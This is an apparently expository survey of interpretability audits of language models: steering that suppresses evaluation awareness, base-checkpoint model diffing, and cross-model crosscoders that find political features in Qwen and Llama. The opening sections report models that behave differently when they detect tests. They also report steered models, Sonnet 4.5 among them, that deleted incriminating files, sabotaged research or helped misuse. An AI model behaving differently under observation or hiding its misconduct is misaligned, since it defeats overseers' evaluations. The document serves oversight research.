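
In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua and colleagues created a model with a known difference of this kind by training Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B, an open-weight model, on synthetic documents. The model learned to add type hints to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints, which note what kind of data a program expects, are harmless and easy to count. The model also learned to treat any contact with Wood Labs, a fictional company, as an evaluation. Some versions then went through expert iteration, in which a model trains on its own answers that show the desired behaviour.

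The steering vector came from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in their framing, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The vector is the last token's activations in the real-user prompt minus those in the evaluator prompt, averaged over the pairs.

Adding this vector should make the model act as if it were in deployment. Donnelly and colleagues describe how Hua and colleagues added it and found that the model wrote fewer type hints during evaluations.

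Plain instructions also had a strong effect on a simpler version of the model. In *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute found that this version used type hints about 70 per cent of the time when told it was being evaluated and 12 per cent when told it was in deployment. The original Nemotron used them 11 or 12 per cent of the time either way. However, most other wordings of the prompts produced a much smaller difference.

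Discarding replies that mention a test does not solve the problem, because a model can behave differently under evaluation without mentioning it. When the same researcher told the model to answer without reasoning, it almost stopped mentioning tests, but it still used type hints about 25 per cent of the time under evaluation and 11 per cent in deployment. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. A gap of 7.0 percentage points persisted in a Nemotron model, and one of 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 model.

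### Steering compared with instructions

Donnelly and colleagues tested the vector on a model that can reveal its test awareness on many kinds of question, not only in coding, although it rarely does so when it acts as an agent. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about fictional "X100" models, which add the sign § to an answer whenever they recognise a test. Further training made the model stop discussing tests in its reasoning. They calculated the vector in the original Qwen model from Hua's 16 pairs, then added it at six layers of the trained model.

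The table shows the percentage of the time the model wrote the sign. In every column, the system prompt identified the model as an X100 model.

| Questions | No intervention | Told it is in deployment | Told this is not an evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
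| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| SG-Bench (jailbreaks) | 19.8 | 15.7 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| WildChat (real chats) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Steering worked better than telling the model it was in deployment, but not as well as telling it it was not being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the deployment message was weak because someone can still test a model after its release.

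The most effective method therefore needed no internal access. But the training documents tied the sign to whether the model believes it is being evaluated, so this model may be unusually responsive to being told directly whether it is. Other models might not believe the statement, and it could look suspicious because library users never say that they aren't running a test.

As a probe, the vector predicted the sign no better than guessing, with a median AUROC of 0.485 across four sets of prompts just before the model began its reasoning. Steering with a direction can therefore change a behaviour even if the direction doesn't predict when that behaviour occurs naturally.

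### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tempting scenarios

Anthropic ran a similar test on a released model that nobody had deliberately trained to act differently under evaluation. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 synthetic scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Without steering, the model misbehaved in none of them, but more than 80 per cent of the time it said that it was in a test.

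The researchers then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one about a fictional scenario and one about a real scenario. Suppressing any one of the directions made the model mention tests significantly less often.

| Model and steering | Scenarios with misbehaviour |
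|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, ten random features suppressed in turn | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, most test-related directions suppressed | 0 to 5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, most effective directions suppressed | 8 to 9% |
| Sonnet 4, no steering | about 11% |

In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rose with steering from zero to one or a few cases, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40 per cent. In a test about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concludes that test awareness explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. It found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators and suggests that recognising a test may simply make ethical principles more salient to it.

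In April 2026, Anthropic again found that steering moderately increased misbehaviour, this time in Claude Mythos Preview. The increase was mainly in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Steering had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

### Attempts on open models

Results on open models have been less consistent. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports mixed effects across models, although steering Qwen3 away from test awareness doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes nine ways of steering Kimi K2.5. Four copied methods from Claude system cards. Of these, only the contrast between fiction and reality worked, and it also changed how much harmful behavior the model showed. A new method raised or lowered test awareness as intended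 but reduced harm at every steering strength, so harm did not simply rise as awareness fell.

There may also be more than one kind of test awareness. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B sometimes reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions and sometimes that the user was testing its limits. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. Steering could reduce the total number of remarks about being tested without reducing those about limits, which are the ones that matter for safety.

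### What a change under steering can mean

If a model behaves worse under steering, it may have a disposition that it hides, or merely holds back, when it recognises a test. But the steering vector may also have damaged the model or changed its representation of something other than testing.

Steering often disrupts models, so it may damage the one being audited. When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B, it returned empty replies at some steering strengths. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that 1 to 5 per cent of a typical steering vector's squared length lies along directions where tiny changes cause erratic behaviour. Steering along those directions alone reversed the intended effect in 53 to 100 per cent of cases.

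Random vectors are the usual control for damage. In the Sonnet 4.5 test, random features of the same length as the test-related features caused no misbehaviour, which is good evidence that the test-related features did not have their effect through damage. The control is weaker for the four directions from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic did not scale them to the same length as the random features. Steering with one of these directions made Sonnet 4.5 delete incriminating files without discussing the decision, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired its reasoning.

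For Mythos Preview, Anthropic made its control vectors from pairs of neutral sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. This is a tougher control than a random vector, because the difference between two real sentences is more likely to affect something the model uses. Anthropic also limited the steering strength to about the highest level at which strange outputs remained negligible. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks each cover only some side effects, so an auditor should still check factual accuracy and general ability under steering.

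None of these controls rules out that the vector changed the wrong concept. The feature for "fake or suspicious content" also promotes words such as "fraud", so suppressing it might make a model less suspicious of users in general, and a gullible model would cooperate with misuse whether or not it had recognised a test. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its vectors directly encode good or bad behaviour, because the prompt pairs don't refer to either and the features don't seem to represent ethics. But a vector could make a model less suspicious without encoding ethics, so this argument doesn't rule out gullibility as the explanation.

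Using several vectors from unrelated examples helps, because they are less likely to share an unwanted concept. The auditor can also steer the model on ordinary enquiries that it already treats as real. Removing test awareness should make little difference there, so if the answers get worse as much as they did in the test, the vector is probably changing something else.

The best way to confirm misbehaviour seen under steering would be to rewrite the test so that it is harder to recognise, then see whether the unsteered model misbehaves in the same way. This check is especially useful because no prompt can reproduce the steered activations exactly. In the open-model survey in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, test awareness depended on how plausible the task was. It disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed system-prompt instructions to reflect on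 the model's own thinking.

### When behaviour does not change

If a model behaves the same under steering, it may have no hidden disposition, or the steering may have failed. An auditor could easily have confused the two with the § model. On general knowledge questions, 90.6 per cent of its answers still contained the § sign after steering, so an auditor might have concluded that the sign had little to do with test awareness. But telling the model that this was not an evaluation removed the sign almost completely.

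An auditor therefore needs a positive control, showing that the method works on a similar model known to behave differently in tests and in real use. It is not enough for the model to mention tests less often, because its behaviour can still differ after the remarks stop. A model might even detect the steering and take it as a sign of a test. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report steering, and the best detected it 95.5 per cent of the time, although nothing suggests that models do this as well without such training.

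The number of scenarios matters too. A steered model that misbehaves in 3 per cent of scenarios still has a 5 per cent chance of showing no misbehaviour in 100 of them.

Suppose the library puts the chance that a model is fair only in tests at 5 per cent, and that steering changes the answers of 30 per cent of such models and 10 per cent of others. If steering doesn't change this model's answers, the likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.90, and the chance falls only to 3.9 per cent. If a positive control had shown that steering changes the answers of 80 per cent of models that are fair only in tests, the same result would lower the chance to 1.2 per cent.

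The library can avoid much of the problem by using its old enquiries, which real people wrote for their own purposes. Few of them will concern the famine or the border war, so the library will have to write more questions on those subjects. It should copy the style of real enquiries, including their spelling mistakes, and send the questions one at a time with the system prompt it plans to use.

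## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base checkpoint

An auditor who has the base checkpoint can look for what fine-tuning changed without asking the model about its values. Both versions can process unrelated text, which contains few cues that the model is being tested. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing. Some methods amplify the difference between the two versions' logits, and others compare their activations. These methods work very well on models trained for one narrow purpose, but they have found much less in models that went through ordinary chat training.

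### Reading a training aim from web text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder and colleagues tested a method they call the Activation Difference Lens on 33 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait. The organisms were made from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to play a game with a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

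The method has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through the original and the fine-tuned model, and record the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all passages, separately for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average difference into words.
4. Add the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated requests, and read the answers.

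Suppose one passage has the activation (1, 2) in the original model and (1.5, 4) in the fine-tuned one, and another has (3, 0) and (3.3, 2.2). The differences are (0.5, 2) and (0.3, 2.2), and their average is (0.4, 2.1). The passages are unrelated, but fine-tuning moved both in nearly the same direction. The first two steps take little compute because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, a token's activation doesn't depend on later tokens, so the program only has to process the beginning of each passage.

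For the third step, the researchers used the logit lens and Patchscope, and Patchscope gave better results. It gives the model a prompt of repeated words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. It then replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the average difference. The model continues the pattern as if the activation were another word to repeat, and its most probable next tokens suggest what the difference represents.

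One model organism was a Qwen2.5 7B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning also made it misbehave on other subjects. Patchscope returned tokens such as "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web text was not about finance. When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks instead.

To measure how useful this information is, the researchers gave it to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model's fine-tuning was for. The agent could also send a few prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Agents without the activation differences got ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and could send up to 50 prompts. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini the true aim and had it grade each agent's description from 1 to 5. For a false-fact model, a description had to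 identify the right topic to get a 2 and include specific facts to score higher. The researchers ran each agent five times on every model.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| with activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| with activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent given the differences named the broad aim more than twice as often as the agent without them, using a tenth as many prompts. The study reports that it got the details right over 30 times as often, but this ratio is imprecise because the other agent hardly ever succeeded. If the percentages count single attempts, that agent's 1 per cent is one or two out of 165. Agents without the differences did very well on the word game because the word-game models play it openly. With a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, the gap on the broad aim grew to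 97 per cent with the differences against 12 per cent without them.

The informed agent got the top grade on the risky-finance model. It described the model's training on speculative investment content and its tendency to recommend extreme risks even outside finance. An auditor who thought to ask the model for investment advice could have found much of this too, but the activation differences gave the agent the topic.

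### Why narrow training is so easy to read

The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions on all of them by representing baking all the time, even at the first token of an unrelated text. To test this explanation, they reset the fine-tuned activation h to the original model's value b along the average difference, whose direction is r:

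h' = h − (h·r − b·r)r

The fine-tuned models then predicted their training documents less accurately. Two of the three models tested predicted ordinary web text more accurately, as one would expect if the constant shift had been harming their predictions on that text. Replacing activations along almost any direction disrupted the third model, Gemma 3 1B, so its result on web text was unclear.

Adding varied text to the training data removed most of the trace. The researchers mixed up to 80,000 ordinary web documents with 40,000 documents containing false facts. Even one ordinary document for every ten false ones weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The mixed training also instilled the false facts less firmly, especially in the Llama model, so the trace shrank partly because the trait itself was weaker.

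In the models trained on harmful advice, however, mixing in unrelated chat data reduced the trace but barely changed the misbehaviour, so a faint trace is poor evidence that a model has only a weak tendency to misbehave. Mixing can also leave a readable trace. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that activation differences in cake-baking models still produced words such as "Cooking" and "Ingredient", and that adding chat data made the activations slightly less natural by its measure.

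Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested more directly whether the way a model acquires a trait affects how easily auditors can read it. They built 61 model organisms with three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they took the stage of OLMo 2 1B's original training in which the model learns which of two answers to prefer, changed some of the data to fit the trait, and repeated the stage.

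Models trained this way were often harder to read than those fine-tuned afterwards. Models that had learned a trait by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. No training method was consistently easiest to read across traits, models and reading techniques. The preference for Italian food is the closest of the three to the favouritism the library worries about. If a developer's ordinary training data leaned towards one database company, the resulting model would probably be more like the realistic version than the risky-finance model.

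Comparing logits works better when the fine-tuning data mixes ordinary documents with false ones. *Diff Mining* records the tokens whose logits rise most from the base model to the fine-tuned one at each position in ordinary text, then counts how often each token is recorded. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixing ratio tested, up to two ordinary documents for each false one. It was also tested on a Llama 3.3 70B model trained to believe that the programs scoring its answers have 52 unusual preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Although the model was then trained to hide this, one pass over web text found tokens related to at least a third of the preferences.

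The researchers already knew all 52 preferences when they matched them to tokens. An auditor who saw "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language) on the list of tokens would know to ask the model about both, but wouldn't know what it had learned about either. The choice of text also mattered, since a preference for colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

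Descriptions in full sentences can look more conclusive than lists of tokens, but they also produce false alarms. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained on different words to test a method that writes such descriptions. For Qwen2.5 7B, 40 per cent of the descriptions of models trained on a word other than "book" mentioned "book".

### What comparison finds after chat training

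Commercial models get their values from much broader training, which may include coding problems, medical questions, refusals and small talk. These examples share no single topic, so a constant shift towards any topic would not help the model predict them. A preference that matters in one conversation in a thousand adds almost nothing to an average over random web text. If it moves the activation by 5 units in those conversations and not at all elsewhere, the average difference is 0.005.

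The Activation Difference Lens revealed very little when its developers compared the base and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models. The differences yielded about as few relevant words as the ordinary activations used as a baseline. The exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", at a single token position in Qwen3 1.7B. Without Qwen's training data, the developers couldn't tell whether the phrases meant anything.

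The researchers also tried three models trained to interpret medical, food or satellite images. This training was broader than that of the model organisms but narrower than chat training. Its traces were faint but sometimes enough to identify the subject. The agent did better with the activation differences alone than when it could also send five prompts. With the prompts, it often named the right subject at first but was then distracted by the models' replies.

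A crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, can look for changes that occur only in some contexts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions. Each feature has a direction in both models, and the lengths of the two directions show where it matters:

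share = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / the longer of the two)

If the lengths are equal, the share is 0.5. If the length is 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the share is 0.975. Researchers had treated features with a share above 0.9 as new in the chat model.

Many of these features also exist in the base model. The standard crosscoder's training penalises the length of directions, which causes two kinds of error. If the base model uses a concept only weakly, the penalty can shrink the concept's direction in that model to zero, so the feature seems to be missing there. The crosscoder may also rebuild the same concept in the base model from other features. In the earlier example of a small dictionary, it might use "a famine that a government caused" for the chat model, and "famine" plus "blaming a government" for the base model. An auditor would then wrongly report that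 chat training had taught the model to blame governments for famines, when the base model already represented this idea.

To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues calculated the multiple of each feature that best fits each model's activations, then divided the base model's multiple by the chat model's. If the multiples are 0.8 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, the ratio is 0.8 and the feature is hardly new. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had marked as new failed a version of this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the highest-scoring features in each batch of text, with no penalty on length, and most of the features it marked as new passed.

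Many of the features that passed concern how a chat model should treat its user. Some respond to requests for harmful instructions, stereotypes or false statements by the user. Another seems to detect questions about the model itself, since its activation was 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" About 40 per cent of the features were active mainly on chat template tokens.

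A library could use features like these to find which subjects trigger refusals. But nobody has a complete list of what chat training taught Gemma, so the study can't show how many changes the crosscoder missed, though there is some evidence that it missed a lot. When the researchers added the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat model to the base model's activations, the gap in next-token predictions shrank by 78 per cent over the first nine tokens of a reply, but only 59 per cent over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did.

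The method also can't distinguish a concept that the model learned during chat training from one that the base model already had but that has become active in new situations. The second kind of change could matter just as much to a value audit. For example, a model that already represented criticism of a government might have learned to treat such criticism as a reason to refuse.

### Delta-Crosscoder on ten organisms

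Ordinary crosscoders have trouble with small changes because they can use only a limited number of features at a time, and features common to both models do more to reduce the overall error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80 per cent of the dictionary for differences between the models and add a second error to the training:

difference error = ‖(b − a) − (W_after − W_before)z‖²

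Here a and b are the activations before and after fine-tuning, z contains the scores of the reserved features, and each W turns those scores into one model's activations. The program can reduce this error only by accounting for what changed. Its training text also includes both models' replies to ordinary prompts, because the effects of fine-tuning are likely to appear in those replies.

They tested the method on ten model organisms of the same four kinds as the study of the Activation Difference Lens. They took the three features most specific to each fine-tuned model and counted a success if steering with at least one of them changed the trained behaviour and the passages that most strongly activated that feature matched the behaviour. The method succeeded on all ten, while other crosscoders succeeded on four to six. In the models trained on harmful advice, it found one feature that controlled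 misbehaviour and another that controlled refusal, so the training had affected more than the quality of the advice.

The crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data where it was available. An outside auditor would rarely have that data, but Kassem and colleagues say that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively. The Activation Difference Lens did about as well as the crosscoder on most of the organisms and better on the cat-loving one, although the two studies used different testing procedures.

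The evidence on false alarms is weaker. When the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, no feature stood out. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models have identical activations. A library would more often compare two models that differ in many harmless ways, and it needs to know how often the method would flag one of those differences. Tests on ten organisms with planted traits can't show this.

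### Finding the right earlier checkpoint

All of these methods require the model from which the fine-tuning started. If a supplier offers the library a model adapted from a Qwen release, the best comparison is with that exact release, because any differences will then come only from the supplier's changes. If the library wants to know what Alibaba's chat training did, it needs the base checkpoint.

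For narrow fine-tuning, it may be good enough to compare the model with an earlier checkpoint than the one it was fine-tuned from. When Minder and colleagues compared models trained on false facts with the base model instead of the chat model they were made from, agents identified the aim of the fine-tuning about equally well. But a weaker trait could easily get lost among the other changes from chat training. Checkpoints from between the stages would help, because an auditor could test each stage separately.

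Developers differ greatly in what they publish. The Allen Institute for AI offers auditors the most with its OLMo models. It releases base and intermediate checkpoints, and Szablewski and colleagues could repeat a stage of OLMo 2 1B's training because the whole process and its data are public. When Swiss public institutions released Apertus in September 2025, they also published intermediate checkpoints and the tools to reconstruct its training data.

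Alibaba publishes base checkpoints for many Qwen models but not their training data. Its 2025 release of Qwen3 had no base checkpoint for the 32-billion-parameter model, the larger of the two models in the main study of censorship. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 without a base checkpoint. An auditor can still probe and steer that model, but can't see what its fine-tuning changed. Because open weights don't guarantee a base checkpoint, a library that wants this kind of audit should ask whether one is available before it chooses a model.

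If the library has both versions, it can start by comparing their answers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes giving two versions the same wide range of prompts and using statistical tests to separate real changes from chance. The library could use its old enquiries as prompts. A base model may not respond to a question as a chat model would, so when one version is a base model, the library should have both continue the opening of an encyclopedia entry.

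### Values the base model already has

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base checkpoint shows only what fine-tuning changed. Suppose a base model learned from state media to play down a government's responsibility for a famine, and its activations for a passage about the famine score 4 along a direction that measures this slant. If the chat model also scores 4, the difference is zero, although both models are slanted. If chat training lowered the score to 3, the difference is −1. An auditor might then overlook the remaining slant and conclude that the developer had trained the model to be fair.

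Fine-tuning may also bring out something that the earlier model could already do. Kassem and colleagues found a feature for false baking facts and added it to the model as it was before that training. The model then agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it normally denied. An earlier checkpoint that behaves well in ordinary tests may therefore already contain much of what the later behaviour needs.

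If historians find that the base model and the chat model both give slanted accounts of the famine, the slant probably came from pretraining. The chat model would be just as unsuitable for the enquiry desk if the slant had come from fine-tuning.

A clean comparison is also weaker evidence of fairness if the model may have inherited a slant from its base checkpoint. Suppose the library puts the chance of a hidden slant at 5 per cent, and its method detects 80 per cent of the slants that fine-tuning adds and falsely flags 10 per cent of fair models. If every slant came from fine-tuning, a clean result would lower the chance to 1.2 per cent. If half came from pretraining and left no difference to detect, the method would catch only 40 per cent of all slants, and a clean result would lower the chance only to 3.4 per cent.

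## Comparing Qwen with Llama to find political differences

Comparing models from different companies may reveal a slant that a model shares with its base checkpoint. A library choosing between two models also cares most about how they differ. But an auditor can't simply subtract one model's activations from the other's. The seventh number in a Qwen activation doesn't correspond to the seventh number in a Llama activation, and the two activations may have different lengths.

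Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, got round this problem with a new kind of crosscoder. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a small DeepSeek model, without specifying in advance what kind of difference to look for.

### A dictionary with three parts

The crosscoder rebuilds both models' activations from one set of features, as it does in a comparison with a base checkpoint. Each feature has a single score but a separate direction in each model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post by the same two researchers, compares the crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary. The method also works for more than two models, as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains, so a library could compare three candidates at once.

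The program first matches up the text, because models split words into tokens differently. One model may have "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". The program widens a window of tokens in each model until both windows cover the same text, then keeps the activation at the last token of each window. Jiralerspong and Bricken collected 100 million pairs of activations this way from the models' middle layers, using equal amounts of web text and real chats. Their dictionaries had 131,072 features, of which about 200 were active at a time.

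To counter an ordinary crosscoder's bias towards shared features, Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. Training minimises

loss = ‖a − W_A f_(A+S)‖² + ‖b − W_B f_(B+S)‖² + αL_aux

Here a and b are the two models' activations. The list f_(A+S) contains the scores of A's own features and the shared features, f_(B+S) contains the equivalent scores for B, and W_A and W_B turn the scores back into activations. The last term, with α = 0.03, revives features that have stopped activating.

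Reserving some dictionary entries for one model helps the crosscoder learn concepts that only that model has. Suppose one entry is still free and could represent either of two concepts. The first exists in both models and would reduce the squared error by 3 in each. The second exists only in Qwen and would reduce Qwen's error by 5. An ordinary crosscoder learns the first concept because it reduces the total error by 6 rather than 5. If the entry is reserved for Qwen, only Qwen's error counts, so the crosscoder learns the second concept, which reduces that error by 5 rather than 3.

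But a reserved entry can still learn a common concept. If the common concept reduced Qwen's error by 5.5, the entry would learn it, and the auditor would find it listed as unique to Qwen. In a test on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, the divided crosscoder found more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but it usually raised more false alarms too. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they see the method as a first screening, in which missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also warns that many features in the reserved parts correspond to shared concepts.

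### From 13,000 features to nine

In the main comparison of Qwen and Llama, the crosscoder reserved 5 per cent of its dictionary, or 6,553 features, for each model. Of these, 5,129 Qwen features and 4,133 Llama features were active and had labels that passed an accuracy test. This was far too many to read, so the researchers had Claude 4.1 Opus flag the ones that might matter for safety. It flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama.

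Most of the flagged features concerned sexual content, violence or hacking, and many had a counterpart in the other model. Qwen and Llama each had their own feature for hacking techniques, for example. The two models refuse requests on these topics in similar ways, so these features don't point to a difference in behaviour. The researchers suspect that the models produce the same refusals through different internal mechanisms.

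The flagging step also made the search less open-ended than the crosscoder. Claude was prompted to look for harmful content, with examples including discrimination, censorship and deception. It would probably consider a feature for a database company harmless, so a library worried about commercial favouritism would have to write its own list of examples.

The table shows the nine politically interesting features from the main run. The researchers trained five divided crosscoders on this pair of models. Three reserved 5 per cent for each model and differed only in their random starting point. The other two reserved 3 and 1 per cent.

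| Feature | Model | Runs that found it | Clear effect when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen | 5 of 5 | yes |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | 4 of 5 | yes |
| China's lending to poorer countries | Qwen | 3 of 5 | yes |
| Hong Kong's political status | Qwen | 2 of 5 | yes |
| Taiwan's relations with China | Qwen | 2 of 5 | yes |
| Falun Gong | Qwen | 1 of 5 | no |
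| Origins of COVID-19 | Qwen | 1 of 5 | no |
| Native American history | Llama | 1 of 5 | no |
| Conservative attacks on opponents | Llama | 1 of 5 | no |

Even the score of five out of five depends on what counts as the same feature. In one run, the label for the Communist Party feature refers to the communist governments of China and North Korea. In another, it covers authoritarian governments, political oppression and censorship in general.

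The Taiwan feature appeared in two of the three runs with identical settings. If that is its true rate, an auditor who trains one crosscoder will miss it a third of the time, and one who trains two will miss it one time in nine. The settings matter too, and an auditor has no obvious way to choose them. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) trained 48 crosscoders to compare different reserved shares, dictionary sizes and numbers of active features.

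An ordinary crosscoder did worse on the same two models. It found one broad version of the Communist Party feature, but about 1,900 other features looked more specific to Qwen, so an auditor who read only the top thousand would have missed it.

### Steering on thirty questions

The researchers had to steer the model to learn that the main Qwen feature controls agreement with the Chinese government. The feature's label mentions human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists, so an auditor who saw only the label might guess that Qwen is unusually critical of the government.

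Qwen answered 30 questions on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom, at steering strengths from −4 to 4. A strength of 1 adds the feature at the highest level it reached in the training text. Claude 4.1 Opus rated each reply from 1 (open discussion) to 5 (obvious propaganda). Adding the feature raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, while the replies stayed coherent. Steering had almost no effect on Llama's ratings.

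When asked about 4 June 1989, the unsteered Qwen declined to give any information. Subtracting the feature produced an answer describing the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian deaths, while adding it produced the claim that the government had acted to maintain social stability.

These ratings measure agreement with the government, not accuracy. When Frank steered the same model, it often described the wrong event, so an auditor would have to check the steered replies against known facts.

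The American exceptionalism feature notably changed Llama's answers only when researchers added it. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, the unsteered Llama listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With the feature added at half its natural maximum, Llama's answer became boastful about America and put it first, citing its economy, armed forces, innovation and human rights. Anthropic reports that subtracting the feature had no notable effect, so there is no sign that it slants Llama's ordinary answers. Subtracting the Communist Party feature, however, did change Qwen's answers.

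To check whether the American feature represented national pride in general, the researchers also asked Llama to describe other countries. With the feature set to 10 times its natural maximum, Llama answered a question about India by praising the United States. This suggests that the feature is specific to America, but that strength is far above anything a user would encounter.

### Copyright refusals in the second comparison

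When the researchers compared GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model, they found an unexpected difference, a feature in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they subtracted it, the model stopped refusing requests for song lyrics, although it mostly invented the words and became much less coherent. When they added it, the model declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

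They found another Communist Party feature, with similar effects, in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek made that model by training a Qwen3 model further, so this is a weaker replication than the same result in an unrelated model would be.

Anthropic describes the Communist Party feature as exactly the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss. Jiralerspong and Bricken write more cautiously that earlier research on censorship had led them to expect the political features, and that only the copyright feature was new to them. Asking both models for song lyrics would also have revealed the copyright difference, but someone would have had to think of asking. The researchers compared their method with other crosscoders rather than with ordinary questioning, so their study can't show how many such differences a good set of questions would have missed.

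### How exclusive the features are

The researchers also needed evidence from outside the crosscoder that these features really belong to one model. They trained a separate linear map that translates directions from one model into the other. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, using three open prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated

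exclusivity = 6 − similarity

The Communist Party, American exceptionalism and copyright features all scored 5, the maximum. But so did Llama features for hiking trails and winter weather, and Qwen features for leap years and installing software on Linux. One Llama feature made Llama talk about floating islands, but when translated into Qwen, it made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". Qwen can presumably represent an island, so the translation may have failed. A high score is therefore weak evidence that two models differ in a way that matters, and the researchers call it a proxy.

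Even if a feature for the Communist Party's positions is "exclusive" to Qwen, Llama may well understand those positions without having a single direction for them. The method also doesn't show whether a developer trained a feature in deliberately or the model picked it up from its data. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends treating any feature that seems to belong to one model as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

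### Comparing replies instead of activations

An auditor can also look for unexpected differences without examining either model's internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, 2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They tried two ways of finding patterns in the replies.

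In the first method, a language model reads each pair of replies and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and the language model sums up each group in a sentence, such as "provides short and concise answers". The program drops a group if fewer than 65 per cent of its differences point to the same model.

The second method runs the replies through a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses Goodfire's sparse autoencoder for that model to show which features are active as it reads. The program picks out the features that appear much more often for one compared model's replies than for the other's, and a language model describes them in sentences. Both methods therefore use only the compared models' replies. The study compares two ways of reading text, so its results are not direct evidence about white-box access.

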